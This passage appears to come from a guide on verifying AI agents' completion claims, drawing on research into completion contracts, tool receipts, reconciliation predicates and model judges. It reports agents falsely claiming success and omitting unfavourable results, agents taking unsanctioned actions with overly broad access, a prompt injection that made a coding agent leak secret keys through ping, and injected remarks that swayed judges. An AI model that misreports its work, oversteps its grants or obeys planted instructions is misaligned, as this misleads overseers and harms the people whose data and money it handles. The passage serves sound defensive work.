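When needs are hard to predict, people are tempted to write a grant such as "process invoices and related tasks". Such a grant may have a valid signature but would permit almost any action. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that agents in tests at UK AISI took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their sandbox, because their access was broader than their intended authority.

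A permission can also allow more than it appears to. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it did not ask before running `ping`, which normally tests whether another computer responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged, which sent them to the attacker. The permission allowed `ping` with any arguments. The paper links at least six of its eleven real attacks partly to excess permissions, although its authors chose the cases to illustrate principles such as limiting permissions.

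Checking the arguments helps when a wrong argument looks different from a right one. The payment service can reject an unknown account number because it has a list of known ones. It can't reject a €480 payment to a genuine supplier for printer paper that never arrived, because the amount, the account and the date satisfy the grant. The finance manager's signature shows that she allowed payments of this kind, but not that the company owes this one. AP2 has the same limit. If someone manipulates a shopping agent into a bad purchase, the mandate caps the loss but doesn't prevent the purchase.

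Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A grant can include only the part of the user's intention that someone wrote down as a condition.

### Whether tight grants cost too much

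In a paper on its approach to agent security, Google argues that conventional restrictions on agents' actions don't account for context and can make agents much less useful. But it also rejects relying on the model's judgment alone, since prompt injection still works. A survey of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, cited by Salerno and colleagues, found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and letting a language model decide permissions. If that model reads the agent's explanation, the agent can gain a permission by asserting something.

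The label-checking systems FIDES and APPA differed widely in how much useful work they prevented. Both restrict actions according to where data came from, so their results are only a rough guide to how much useful work narrow permissions would prevent.

The company can estimate the cost of the invoice agent's grants directly. Suppose they block 12 legitimate actions a week, such as a payment to a supplier who isn't yet on file, and each takes €4 of a clerk's time, or about €2,500 a year in total. If one false change of bank details costs €40,000 before the supplier complains, the grants pay for themselves by preventing one such loss every 16 years. The estimate leaves out the cost of late payments, which could matter more than the clerk's time if a supplier stops deliveries.

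Tight restrictions are harder to justify for a general-purpose assistant whose task changes every hour, so it makes sense to be strict about some of its permissions and generous with others. Reading contracts can't cause a false payment, so letting an agent read every contract in the company may be worth the time it saves, provided the agent can't send them to outsiders. The invoice agent could send them out, because it emails payment notices to suppliers. Before widening what it can read, the company should have the mail system build each notice from a fixed template and the bank's own record of the payment.

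## Confirming a claim against the state of the system

A grant can't show whether the printer paper arrived, so a clerk still has to ask the buyer. A program can check many other statements by testing a *state predicate*, a condition on a system's records that is either true or false at a given moment. "The warehouse database holds a scan for every item on order 7731" is a state predicate, but "The delivery went smoothly" isn't, because no record can show whether it's true.

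### What makes a confirmation independent

Someone other than the agent has to write the criterion before the work starts. If the invoice agent decides what counts as a delivery, it can accept the supplier's dispatch note, which shows only that the goods left the supplier. The criterion has to describe the outcome the company needs, because an action can take place without producing that outcome, as in the coding agents' reports that Yang and colleagues studied.

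The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence, even indirectly, for example by changing the order number a program uses to look up the delivery.

The check also shouldn't use the agent's narrative. A clerk who reads "the driver left the pallet at the back gate, so there is no scan" may excuse the missing scan. A program that takes the order number from the purchasing system and looks for the scan avoids this problem because the explanation isn't part of its input.

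Finally, the evidence must come from the right time. It can be too old, as in a case from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. Evidence can also come too early, since a bank may accept a payment order within seconds and reject the payment that night.

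Claims of success need these checks most. When *AgentSWE* compared agents' reports with the records of their work, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, and a deceptive agent could also invent a failure, for example to get more access.

### The parts of a completion contract

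*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) tested a check that meets all of these criteria, called a *completion contract*. An operator fills it in from a template before the agent starts, and the agent cannot influence its terms. The table shows the contract's five parts for one of the experiment's tasks and for a payment notice in the invoice example.

| Part | Copying a file to site B | Telling a supplier "We have paid your invoice" |
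|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Site B holds as many bytes of the file as the original had | The bank's record shows a payment with this invoice's reference, amount and account |
| Start | Just before the agent begins | When the payment service sends the order |
| Deadline | 30 seconds later | The end of the next working day |
| Responsible party | The agent | The agent |
| Recovery policy | Run the agent again, wait, or stop and mark the task as unverified | Wait one more day, then ask a clerk |

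A verifier, an ordinary program outside the agent's session, reads the state of the service every few seconds until the deadline. It can't change anything, and its readings never enter the agent's context. It then gives one of three verdicts:

- **Fulfilled:** a reading no later than the deadline satisfied the predicate.
- **Violated:** the verifier could read the state, but no reading satisfied the predicate in time.
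- **NotDetermined:** the verifier couldn't read enough to decide.

If P is the predicate, s(t) the state at time t, t₀ the start and D the time allowed, then

Fulfilled ⇔ P(s(t)) is true for some reading at a time t with t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₀ + D

A failed reading never counts as success. If the file arrives late, the verdict remains Violated, but the record also shows the arrival. The predicate needs to hold on only one reading for a file copy, because the copy normally stays where it is. A bank can return a payment days later, so the company may want the predicate for a payment to hold on several readings in a row.

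### Five ways of accepting "done"

The experiment used Onedata, a live service that joins independently run storage sites. Changes take time to spread between sites, even when every call succeeds. Agents had to copy a file to a named site (placement) or delete a file from every site. A deletion satisfied the predicate only if the file's path was gone and no site still held its bytes.

Seven models from five families, ranging from small open-weight models to Claude Sonnet 5, did each task eight times, for 56 trials per condition. In another set of 56 placements, the researchers delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, so no copy could meet the 30-second deadline.

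Orzechowski and colleagues then applied five acceptance policies to the same recorded trials. A *false pass* occurs when a check accepts a false statement, here that the task is complete.

| Policy | False passes, normal placement (23 failures) | Successes not accepted, normal placement (33 successes) | False passes, delayed placement (56 failures) | False passes, deletion (16 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
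| Accept the agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Accept unless a call fails or a health alarm fires | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Ask a model to judge the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Read the state once, when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Read the state until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is all zeros because the researchers judged the other four policies against this one. It is the right standard if the company wants to know whether the file arrived in time, but the zeros don't measure this policy's accuracy.

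In the normal placements, agents reported completion in 21 of the 23 trials that failed and 24 of the 33 that succeeded, so almost half of their 45 completion reports were false. A looser deadline would have changed this only slightly, because 19 of the 23 missing copies never arrived while the verifier was monitoring.

In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had read something from the service before reporting. Six agents found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and four mistook the total size of a folder for the size of the file. Most of the others reported copies that arrived after the deadline.

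Clearer instructions helped the agents do the work, but didn't make their reports reliable. In a separate comparison, agents received the exact target, the condition and the deadline, along with an instruction to keep checking. Failures fell from 23 of 56 trials to 8, but the agents still reported success in 6 of those 8.

Monitoring calls and alarms worked worst when the transfer was slow, because every component was healthy and every call had succeeded. The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5 without access to the service's state, made almost no false passes, but it failed to accept 20 of 33 successful placements and all 40 successful deletions.

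Checking a claim with a single reading worked well for placements but accepted 9 of the 16 failed deletions as successful. One reading can mislead if it is taken after the deadline, or if the file is gone from the listing but a site still stores its bytes. A company that had tested this policy only on placements would have trusted it too much.

### With the contract enforced

In new trials, a gate released the agent's completion report if the verdict was Fulfilled. If the verdict was Violated, the gate ran the agent again, waited for the service, or did both, depending on where the records showed the fault. For example, some models had entered a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call but copied nothing, so the gate started a new attempt with the correct identifier.

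The study ran 112 placements, half of them with the delay. The gate admitted 109 as complete and ended the other 3 as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, so the true rate of contradiction is plausibly below about 3.4%. All 56 placements without the delay eventually finished, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. With the delay, every first attempt missed its deadline, but 53 of the 56 placements succeeded later. The gate also admitted all 50 deletions in this part of the study, and no later reading contradicted them.

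The gate added 5–17% to model spending for the two models with usable billing data, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Those figures come from only eight trials per model and condition. For Sonnet 5 without the delay, 16.8% more spending raised completions from five of eight on time to all eight with recoveries included. The verifier used about a third of one processor core with 100 contracts open at once.

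The later readings checked the same condition as the gate, so they show that the files stayed in place but not that their contents were correct. A file of the correct length filled with zeros would pass. The study also covers only one service, two tasks and one kind of planted fault, and it excludes agents that try to evade the check.

A strategic liar would look for such a gap. To guard against one, the company should compare a *checksum*, a short code computed from the whole file, with a value it recorded before the agent started. It also needs to limit what the agent does during the task, because checking a predicate about one file doesn't detect damage to others. In the experiment, a separate control blocked 117 attempts to use tools outside the task.

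### A finish check that never receives the agent's account

Writing a predicate for every task takes work, and some designers try to avoid it. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for desktop software. Its *finish gate* applies one general check to any task. The gate is a model that receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages, plans or reasons for finishing. It has to find the file or record that the instruction asks for, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

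In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A complete copy was in the downloads folder, but the gate opened the calendar's own store, found eight events and sent the agent back.

The overall results were much weaker. On 108 long tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, 76 imperfect results reached the gate, which rejected 8 and passed 68. Only 14 of those passes were errors that a structural check could have caught, such as a file in the wrong place. Most of the others involved wrong values or faulty reasoning. The gate read the same sources as the agent, interpreted them the same way and reached the same wrong answer. It didn't depend on the agent's account, but it had no separate criterion for the correct value.

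The gate was still worth having, because the share of fully completed tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1% without it. For the invoice agent, however, a wrong amount is a bigger worry than a missing file, and the company can write predicates for amounts once and reuse them for every invoice.

### Admitting claims one at a time

An agent often makes many claims during a task, and later steps depend on them. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAMMA*, address this in a memory system for a simulated robot. One model watches camera frames and proposes lines for a written memory, such as "completed: press the first button". Another model reads the memory and chooses the next step. A program sorts the models' claims into types, covering events, progress and the positions of objects, and compares each one with what an object detector finds in the frames. It then does one of four things:

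- **Admit:** the evidence supports the claim, which takes effect.
- **Defer:** the evidence hasn't appeared yet, so the claim has no effect and the program checks it again at the next step.
- **Correct:** the program replaces a detail, such as a wrong position, with the one the evidence supports.
- **Reject:** the program discards the claim, for example because it duplicates another.

When the robot presses a button, its gripper hides the button from view. As long as the detector finds the button in every frame, the program defers the model's claim that the press is complete, and the robot tries again. Liu and colleagues found that without this check, the model tended to report an action as complete at the time such actions usually finish, whether or not the action had happened.

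Average success across 16 tasks was 51.2% without the checks and 66.0% with them. With a much smaller model, it rose from 32.3% to 57.4%. The model couldn't judge the direction of a movement better than chance, so on two tasks a program supplied those claims instead. The tests were all run in simulation, with predicates that people had fitted to each type of claim.

Deferral would suit the progress notes that the invoice agent writes for its next session. "Delivery query resolved" could stay pending until the payment service finds the scan. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for computer-use agents, with a list that marks each requirement as pending, verified or invalidated. Only a verifier's decision can change a requirement's status. The full system raised one open model's success rate on desktop tasks from 31.6% to 62.2%, but it also changed how the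 agent planned and remembered, so the gain can't all be attributed to the list.

### Signed tool receipts

Sometimes the question is whether the agent used a tool at all and what came back. A *tool receipt* is a signed record of a tool call. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that uses receipts as follows:

1. The agent requests a tool call, and the runtime, the software around the model, carries it out.
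2. The runtime records the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and key facts such as a sender or a price.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that the model can't read.
4. The agent writes its reply and names the receipt that supports each claim.
5. A program compares the claims with the receipts and labels the reply before the user reads it.

If the agent reports five emails and the receipt shows three, the program flags the claim. Basu reports that in a test on 1,200 replies with planted errors and 600 clean ones, the program caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean replies. The six types of error were equally common, but their separate detection rates average 87%, so the 91% figure may be slightly high. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones agents make unprompted.

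Two other designs tighten the procedure. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) distinguishes a call that the system refused to run from one that ran and failed. It releases a reply only if every claim to have changed something matches a receipt from the current turn. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the action attest to the receipt. For a payment, that would be the bank, which is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the agent.

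A receipt is evidence about a tool call, but it may not show the final outcome. If the bank's software returned "accepted", the receipt for that response is genuine even if the bank rejects the payment overnight. A valid receipt also doesn't help if the tool returned wrong data. Receipts are therefore best at catching lookups the agent invented and results it misquoted, while the completion contract covers what happened after the call.

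### Proof checkers

Mathematics has an unusually strong version of this arrangement. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A relatively small program called the kernel tests whether each proof follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so users can accept one from a strategic liar as safely as one from an honest mathematician, provided the liar can't tamper with the checking process.

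The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. It describes checks of increasing strength:

- Double check marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof of the current theorem. An earlier result that it uses may still have a gap.
- A list of the proof's *axioms*, the assumptions it takes for granted, exposes such gaps and any assumption that the author added.
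- A tool called lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that slipped in a theorem without checking it.
- A tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and checks the exported result outside it, against a theorem statement that someone wrote in a trusted environment.

According to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement as the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The guarantee depends on the sandbox and the kernel working correctly.

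It also assumes that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose the company wants a proof that its payment program never overdraws an account. If the formal statement represents the balance as a natural number, which can't be negative, the theorem is true however badly the program behaves, and a proof checker will accept the proof. Someone has to read the statement to catch the error, but it is much shorter to read than the proof.

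### A predicate for "the accounts are reconciled"

The finance director in the invoice example has the same problem when she decides what "reconciled" should mean. She has good reason not to accept the agent's claim without checking it. In 2026, Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reported that the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt.

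Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *FinBalance* that a model can report a wrong balance sheet even when its own ledger entries lead to the right one. They gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for ledger entries and a final balance sheet. A program then computed the balance sheet that followed from each model's entries. For four of the models, the computed version was right 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the reported one. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but it reported the correct one in only 6.7%. A predicate should therefore work from the individual records and ignore any total in the agent's report.

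The obvious predicate is still too weak:

total payments in the ledger = total payments on the bank statement

Suppose the payment service loses its connection while paying a €3,000 invoice from a paper supplier. It sends the payment again, although the first one went through. On the same day, the bank rejects a €3,000 payment to a steel supplier that has closed its account. The ledger shows one payment to each supplier, and the bank statement shows two to the paper supplier. Both lists contain two payments and add up to €6,000, so the predicate accepts the agent's report that the accounts are reconciled, even though the steel supplier has not been paid.

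A better version compares the payments one by one. Let L be the week's payments in the ledger and S those on the bank statement. An entry l in L matches an entry s in S if both have the same payment reference, account and amount, and their dates are at most two working days apart. The accounts are reconciled if

every l in L matches exactly one s in S  
∧ every s in S matches exactly one l in L  
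∧ opening balance + receipts − payments = closing balance  
∧ no ledger entry from a closed week has changed

The double payment now fails because one ledger entry matches two entries on the statement, and the steel supplier's entry matches none. The third line uses only the bank's figures and catches a statement with missing entries.

The last line stops anyone from balancing this week's accounts by altering last week's. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general rule for agents that operate software. Its verifier requires that the intended changes are visible and that protected facts are unchanged. It also requires evidence that the agent made the change, so an agent can't take credit for something that was already true.

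Real accounts always contain a few differences, and the predicate is only as strong as the rule for excusing them. GAO's 1998 report *Issues Regarding Reconciliations of Fund Balances with Treasury Accounts* describes how some US agencies arbitrarily wrote off large unresolved differences between their records and the Treasury's, or changed their accounts to match the Treasury's figures without knowing which number was correct. Auditors reported that improper reconciliations had contributed to undetected fraud and mismanagement at two agencies. An AI agent that is allowed to post adjustments could make the same kinds of write-offs and changes in seconds. Only a clerk should be able to excuse an unmatched payment, and the invoice agent shouldn't have permission to post adjustments.

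The program should send the list of differences to the clerk, even if the agent also gets a copy. When Tumpati and colleagues told models where their balance sheets disagreed with their entries, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions between the source documents. They may have concentrated on making the figures agree.

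The program can run the comparison every morning, using a statement it downloads directly from the bank, and return a verdict on Friday's report the following Tuesday. If the verdict is Fulfilled, the director closes the week. If it is Violated, the clerk gets a list of the unmatched payments. If the bank's system is down and the verdict is NotDetermined, the week stays open.

Even this predicate doesn't check the invoices themselves. In one part of the *FinBalance* tests, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, so the separate check against the order and delivery is still necessary.

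### Claims that no state check reaches

The bank's record shows that the paper supplier received €3,000 twice, but not why. If the agent blames a lost connection, it may be right, but the final state would look the same if the agent had submitted the invoice twice.

The cause of a failure is difficult to establish even when researchers have planted the fault themselves. In the delayed placements, Orzechowski and colleagues found that the records supported a conclusion about the cause in only 37 of the 55 trials they could score. All 37 conclusions were correct. In the other 18 trials, the agent had never made a valid request, so the delay left no trace. In 28 of 39 failures without a planted fault, the program's conclusion agreed with the researchers' blind assessment.

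The company can sometimes test a suspected cause by reproducing it. An engineer could cut the connection during a payment in a test system and see whether the service pays twice. The company can also choose a remedy that works whatever the cause was. If the payment service rejects any second payment with the same reference, the company won't pay twice, whether the repeat came from a lost connection or a duplicate call by the agent.

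Records can usually settle part of a judgement such as "this supplier is unreliable". A program can confirm that the supplier missed 6 of its last 40 delivery dates, but not that this is too many or that the supplier will miss the next one. Basu's system similarly labels inferences separately and checks only that their premises appear in the tool results. But the agent supplies these labels, and Basu warns that a dishonest model could present every inference as a tool result. It is safer to treat each claim as unconfirmed unless a program has matched it to a record.

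Research conclusions depend on which results the agent chose to include. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which the version it delivered performed worse. Checking the reported figures would have caught the false zeros, but only comparing the report with the complete set of runs would have exposed the omission. Whoever commissions the research should therefore decide beforehand which runs count, have the system log all of them, and recompute the results from the log.

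Recomputing the results doesn't settle what they mean. Suppose the invoice agent concludes from a year of invoices that a new packaging supplier would save the company 8%. A program can recalculate the price difference from every invoice, but the old records don't show whether the new boxes will break. The company could place a €2,000 trial order and count the damaged deliveries before signing a contract for the year.

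## Using a second AI model as the check

Some of the company's invoices are for work that leaves no record to query. Suppose a consultant bills €450 for half a day of advice on warehouse layout, and the invoice agent reports that the consultant did the work as agreed. Advice leaves no scan, so no state predicate can settle the claim, and someone has to compare the consultant's notes with the order. Clerks could read the documents behind all 1,000 weekly payments, but at €4 per check this would cost €4,000 a week. Companies therefore give such reading to a second AI model, which researchers call a *judge*.

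A judge's access determines what it can check. If it reads only the agent's report, it can spot a contradiction but can't tell a real delivery from an invented one. If it also has the transcript, it can compare the report with the tool calls behind it, as the detector for coding agents' work reports does. With access to the live system, it can open the database or run the tests itself.

### Confident endings

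Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested transcript judges on *false success*, where an agent says it finished a task but the system's state shows it did not. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 616 of 1,730 failed conversations, the agent claimed success, for example by announcing a refund it never issued.

Five judge models, all now old, read a sample of conversations under five prompts. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when it read conversations without the agent's final message. It scored 0.576 with that message included.

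The agents' wording explains much of this. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated conversations with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than conversations in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. Removing the prose didn't solve the problem. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to apps, and the best score was 0.537. Advani found that the judges took long lists of calls as evidence of success, even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

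A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it hadn't seen in training. Advani reports that when each method flags 10% of cases, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The published rates imply that almost half of the judge's test cases were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge could have found only a little over a fifth of the false successes in its test cases by flagging 10% of those cases. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

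The classifier needs examples whose true outcomes have been checked. The invoice company could get these from its 850 larger payments a week, where warehouse scans expose false statements. If 0.5% of the statements are false, it would have 50 examples of false statements in about 12 weeks. But examples about missing pallets may not help with consulting invoices. In Advani's tests, classifiers trained on airline conversations and applied to retail ones, or the reverse, scored no more than about 0.7.

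### Judges that inspect the work themselves

Access to the live system should help, since the judge no longer depends on the agent's wording. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false remark could still change the verdict of a judge with this access. They used four models and five sets of tasks, ranging from database changes to web research. Each judge had the full transcript and tools for inspecting the finished work.

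The judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a sentence added to the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion from the judge's. The researchers knew the right answers from the benchmarks' own tests.

When the remark contradicted a correct verdict, Claude Opus 4.7 switched to the wrong one in 287 of 747 cases (38%). In the worst case, where false remarks target only correct verdicts, its accuracy would fall from 76.3%, the highest of the four, to 47.0%, the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would fall from 74.7% to 66.8%.

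In one example, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge found all 200 and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then marked the work as failed because it deferred to the expert. According to the models that classified the errors, this pattern accounted for 75% of Opus 4.7's overturned verdicts and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. Giving the judge more tools wouldn't fix this, because it had already found the right answer.

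On most of the tasks, verdicts were more vulnerable to false remarks about failure than about success. But false remarks about success are more dangerous at a trust boundary because they cause false passes. They turned correct failing verdicts into passes in 5% of cases on terminal tasks, 14% on web research, 18% on file tasks, 34% on database tasks and 36% on software fixes.

An agent could write such a remark itself, for example by putting "the finance manager has already checked this" in an invoice's notes. In the experiments, a remark in the middle of the transcript had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions.

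When Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, adding a line that warned it not to rely on earlier reviews reduced the share of correct verdicts it abandoned from 18% to 5%. Making it cite a specific observation for each requirement reduced the share only to 16%. The researchers knew what the false remark would look like when they wrote the warning, so a company shouldn't count on getting the share down to 5%. It is safer to keep other people's and models' verdicts out of the judge's input. For the consulting invoice, a program can give the judge the order and the consultant's notes but leave out the agent's summary.

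### How often two models miss the same claim

Withholding the agent's account doesn't make a judge independent, because two models can misread the same document in the same way. Suppose two judges each miss a share m of false claims. If their misses are unrelated, both miss m² of them. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then

share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

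The second term is the covariance of the two judges' misses. When m = 10%, 1% of false claims get past both judges if ρ = 0, and 5.5% do if ρ = 0.5. A company that assumes independence when ρ is 0.5 would expect fewer than a fifth of the false passes it gets.

Several studies have measured ρ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open-weight models assess the same true and false statements, and read the assessments from both the models' answers and their internal activity. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 current models' answers to test questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The table applies the correlations from these studies to two judges that each miss 10% of false claims.

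| Measurement | Same family: ρ | Both miss | Different families: ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, internal activity | 0.36 | 4.2% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 4.6% | 0.38 | 4.4% |
| Kohli, average over all pairs, nearly all from different families | – | – | 0.39 | 4.5% |

None of these studies tested judges on agents' reports, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They suggest that choosing a judge from another family reduces joint misses by less than one percentage point. Better accuracy helps more. At ρ = 0.36, halving each judge's miss rate to 5% reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 2.0%. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors were more correlated, so choosing more accurate judges can make them less independent.

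The case for using a judge from another model family is stronger when the judge reads the agent's own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models, now old, at both solving problems and checking solutions. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. A company should therefore prefer a judge from another family if the cost is similar, and test it on past invoices with known outcomes.

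Adding more judges helps little. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.2, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases.

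Models can also agree because they misunderstand the task in the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models about a statement and, separately, its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. This method can't find errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

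All these rates are averages, and an agent that lies strategically can exploit the kinds of cases that both judges get wrong. If both judges accept any consulting invoice that comes with a long, professional report, the agent can attach such a report to every false invoice. These correlations also don't measure the risk that a judge cooperates with the agent.

### Teams that check less

When several agents share a job, they could in principle check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which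 goal to miss.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

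To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete sepsis program on real data, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. Reading a colleague's results didn't count as testing the program. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. On the recommender task, the behaviours explained 16% of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically significant.

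Reviews by other programmers, separate reviewers or the manager didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat didn't reliably help either. On the sepsis task, giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, raised the score by 26 points. Adding a safety document written by the manager increased the gain to 32 points.

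These scores measure how agents balanced two goals, not whether they told the truth. Still, the result is relevant if the invoice company uses separate agents to read invoices, match them with deliveries and make payments, because each could assume that another had checked the warehouse. The company should therefore leave that check to the payment service.

### Repetition that looks like confirmation

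Suppose the matching agent guesses that a pallet has arrived and writes "goods received: yes". A second agent, which answers suppliers' emails, reads that field and writes "delivery confirmed" in the supplier's file. A third prepares an approval request for the finance manager and writes "two records confirm the delivery". To the manager, this looks like two sources, but both records come from the matching agent's guess.

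The company can prevent this by storing the evidence for each claim next to it.

| Claim | Written by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Goods received: yes" | Matching agent | None |
| "Delivery confirmed" | Email agent | The matching agent's field |
| "Two records confirm the delivery" | Approval agent | The two entries above |

A program can trace each entry to its origin and count the different outside records. Here the count is zero. If the matching agent had used a warehouse scan, the count would be one, however many agents repeated the claim. The request should show the manager this count and a link to the scan, if there is one.

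The software that runs the agents can fill in the evidence column from signed tool receipts, as long as it also checks that each scan belongs to the right order.

Asking another model to weigh the repeated claims would be riskier, because an earlier verdict can influence that model. In a separate test by Brown and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 checked an agent's work for types of error. When a note said that an earlier AI judge had found errors, Sonnet reported, on average, an additional 38% of the error types it had previously left unmarked. When the note credited a domain expert instead, the figure was 80%.

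### Where a model check is worth having

A second model can check every invoice, while the clerk asks buyers about only 5% of the small ones. Assuming, for illustration, that each check costs 5 cents, checking all 150 small payments would cost €7.50 a week, compared with €600 for asking every buyer. The model also applies the same instructions to the last invoice as to the first.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence of how many errors a model can catch. It tested a set of model judges that each looked for one kind of problem, such as a badly made tool call or a departure from the plan. Together, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in research agents' transcripts, while a single general judge found at most 154. Repeated runs gave similar scores. However, the 95% detection rate doesn't account for false alarms, and most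 of the paper's authors work at Snowflake, which sells a data agent that they also tested.

A judge's consistency is a drawback when the agent lies strategically, because wording that gets past the judge once will probably work again. The danger is greatest where a single mistaken approval is expensive. If two judges together miss 4.2% of false bank-details requests and each successful one costs €40,000, the company loses about €1,700 on average per false request. A phone call to the supplier costs a few euros, and its result doesn't depend on how convincing the request sounds.

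| Statement | What a second model can add | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Goods received: yes", under €500 | Picks out suspicious payments for a clerk to check | The buyer's answer |
| "Matches order and delivery", above €10,000 | Lists differences between the order and the invoice | The manager's own reading of the records |
| "Accounts reconciled" | Suggests causes for unmatched payments | The program's comparison, with any exceptions left to the clerk |
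| "This supplier has new bank details" | Nothing that could replace the phone call | The supplier's answer |
| "I need to edit supplier records" | Nothing, because the request is mostly the agent's own account | The fixed rule against it |
| "The bank can't recall this payment" | Nothing that the bank can't answer better | The bank's answer |

For the other rows, a program can read the warehouse scans, the bank's record or the number of emails, so a second model would only add a source of error.

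The consulting invoice belongs in the first row. A judge can notice that the consultant's notes describe a different warehouse, but can't tell whether the consultant spent half a day on site. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with maths and logic puzzles, where an answer can be easier to check than to find. It helped less with factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

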